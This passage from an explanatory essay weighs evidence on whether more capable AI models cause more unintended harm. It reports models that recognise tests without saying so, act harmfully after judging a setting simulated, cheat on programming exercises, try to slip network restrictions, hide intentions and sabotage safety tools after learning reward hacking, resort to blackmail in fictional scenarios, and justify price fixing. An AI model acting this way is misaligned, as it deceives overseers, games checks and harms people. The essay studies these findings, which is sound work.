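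Both kinds of distortion are plausible. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and estimated that, in about 29 percent of the records from its main set of behavioural tests, the model represented the possibility of being in a test without stating it. Anthropic hadn't used this method on earlier models, so we can't tell whether the rate has changed. In AISI's October follow-up, newer Claude models attacked less often and more often stated that they were being tested. The drop in attacks could therefore reflect greater care, better detection of tests, or both.

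Anthropic's simulated exercise may instead have overstated the risk of harm. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model treated the situation as fake in some respect, and it was fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This makes their severe-harm rates of about 30 percent less alarming, but only somewhat, because Mythos 5 gave the same reason while attacking real systems.

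### Abler agents and flawed rewards

The oldest evidence that capability can increase unintended harm comes from agents with a badly chosen reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in simulated settings such as traffic control, using rewards that only roughly matched what the designers wanted. When they made the agents more capable, for example with larger networks or longer training, the agents often earned more reward but did worse at what the designers wanted.

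In the traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. A more capable agent learned to hold cars back from joining the highway, so the cars on it kept moving fast while the others waited. In some settings, behaviour changed abruptly once capability passed a certain point, so a designer who had tested only the weaker agents would have had no warning.

These agents had no information about what their designers wanted except the reward. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so Loosemore and Pinker could fairly object that it should understand its designers' intention. Anthropic tests something close to this by giving models programming problems that they can pass only by cheating. According to *Section 4a*, Opus 4.6 cheated in 45 percent of cases and Mythos Preview in 37.5 percent. When the instructions discouraged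 cheating, the rates fell to 37.5 and 20 percent.

The more capable model therefore cheated less, the opposite of the 2022 result, and the instruction had a larger effect on it. Better understanding seems to help when someone states the rule clearly. But Mythos Preview still cheated in a fifth of cases after the instruction, so misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. In about 0.05 percent of training episodes, it also tried, usually without success, to get around network restrictions and download data that would let it skip the assigned work.

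Learning to cheat can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which a model learned to exploit flaws in real programming exercises that the company used for training. The model then began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious people and sabotaging safety tools, none of which it had been trained to do, as IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* recounts. Telling the model during training that exploiting the exercises was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the other misbehaviour, apparently because the model no longer associated cheating with being a bad actor. Anthropic used this technique as a backup when it trained Mythos Preview.

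A comparison in Anthropic's September assessment comes close to holding capability fixed. Researchers tested Anthropic's models in a scenario based on an earlier security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. None of the released models they tested repeated the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on exercises that reward cheating carried out parts of it. The two versions of Opus 4.8 presumably had about the same skills, so the difference most likely came from what their training rewarded.

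### Training a model's values

If training can make a model's aims worse, it may also be able to improve them. In earlier tests, Claude and other leading models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios. Anthropic traced Claude's behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in preserving itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. This partly supports Heylighen's view that language models absorb values from human writing, but these can include the values of fictional villains.

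Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of correcting this in older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from making the choice. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how it wants the model to act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but didn't improve results on separate audits.

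The experiment changed the model's training but not its size, so it supports the view that restraint comes from aims. It also suggests that teaching a model reasons carries over to new situations better than drilling it on examples. But a score of zero on a test of fictional dilemmas may be a poor guide to how a model behaves during a day-long task with real tools. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, a later model, found justifications for fixing prices in a business simulation, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.
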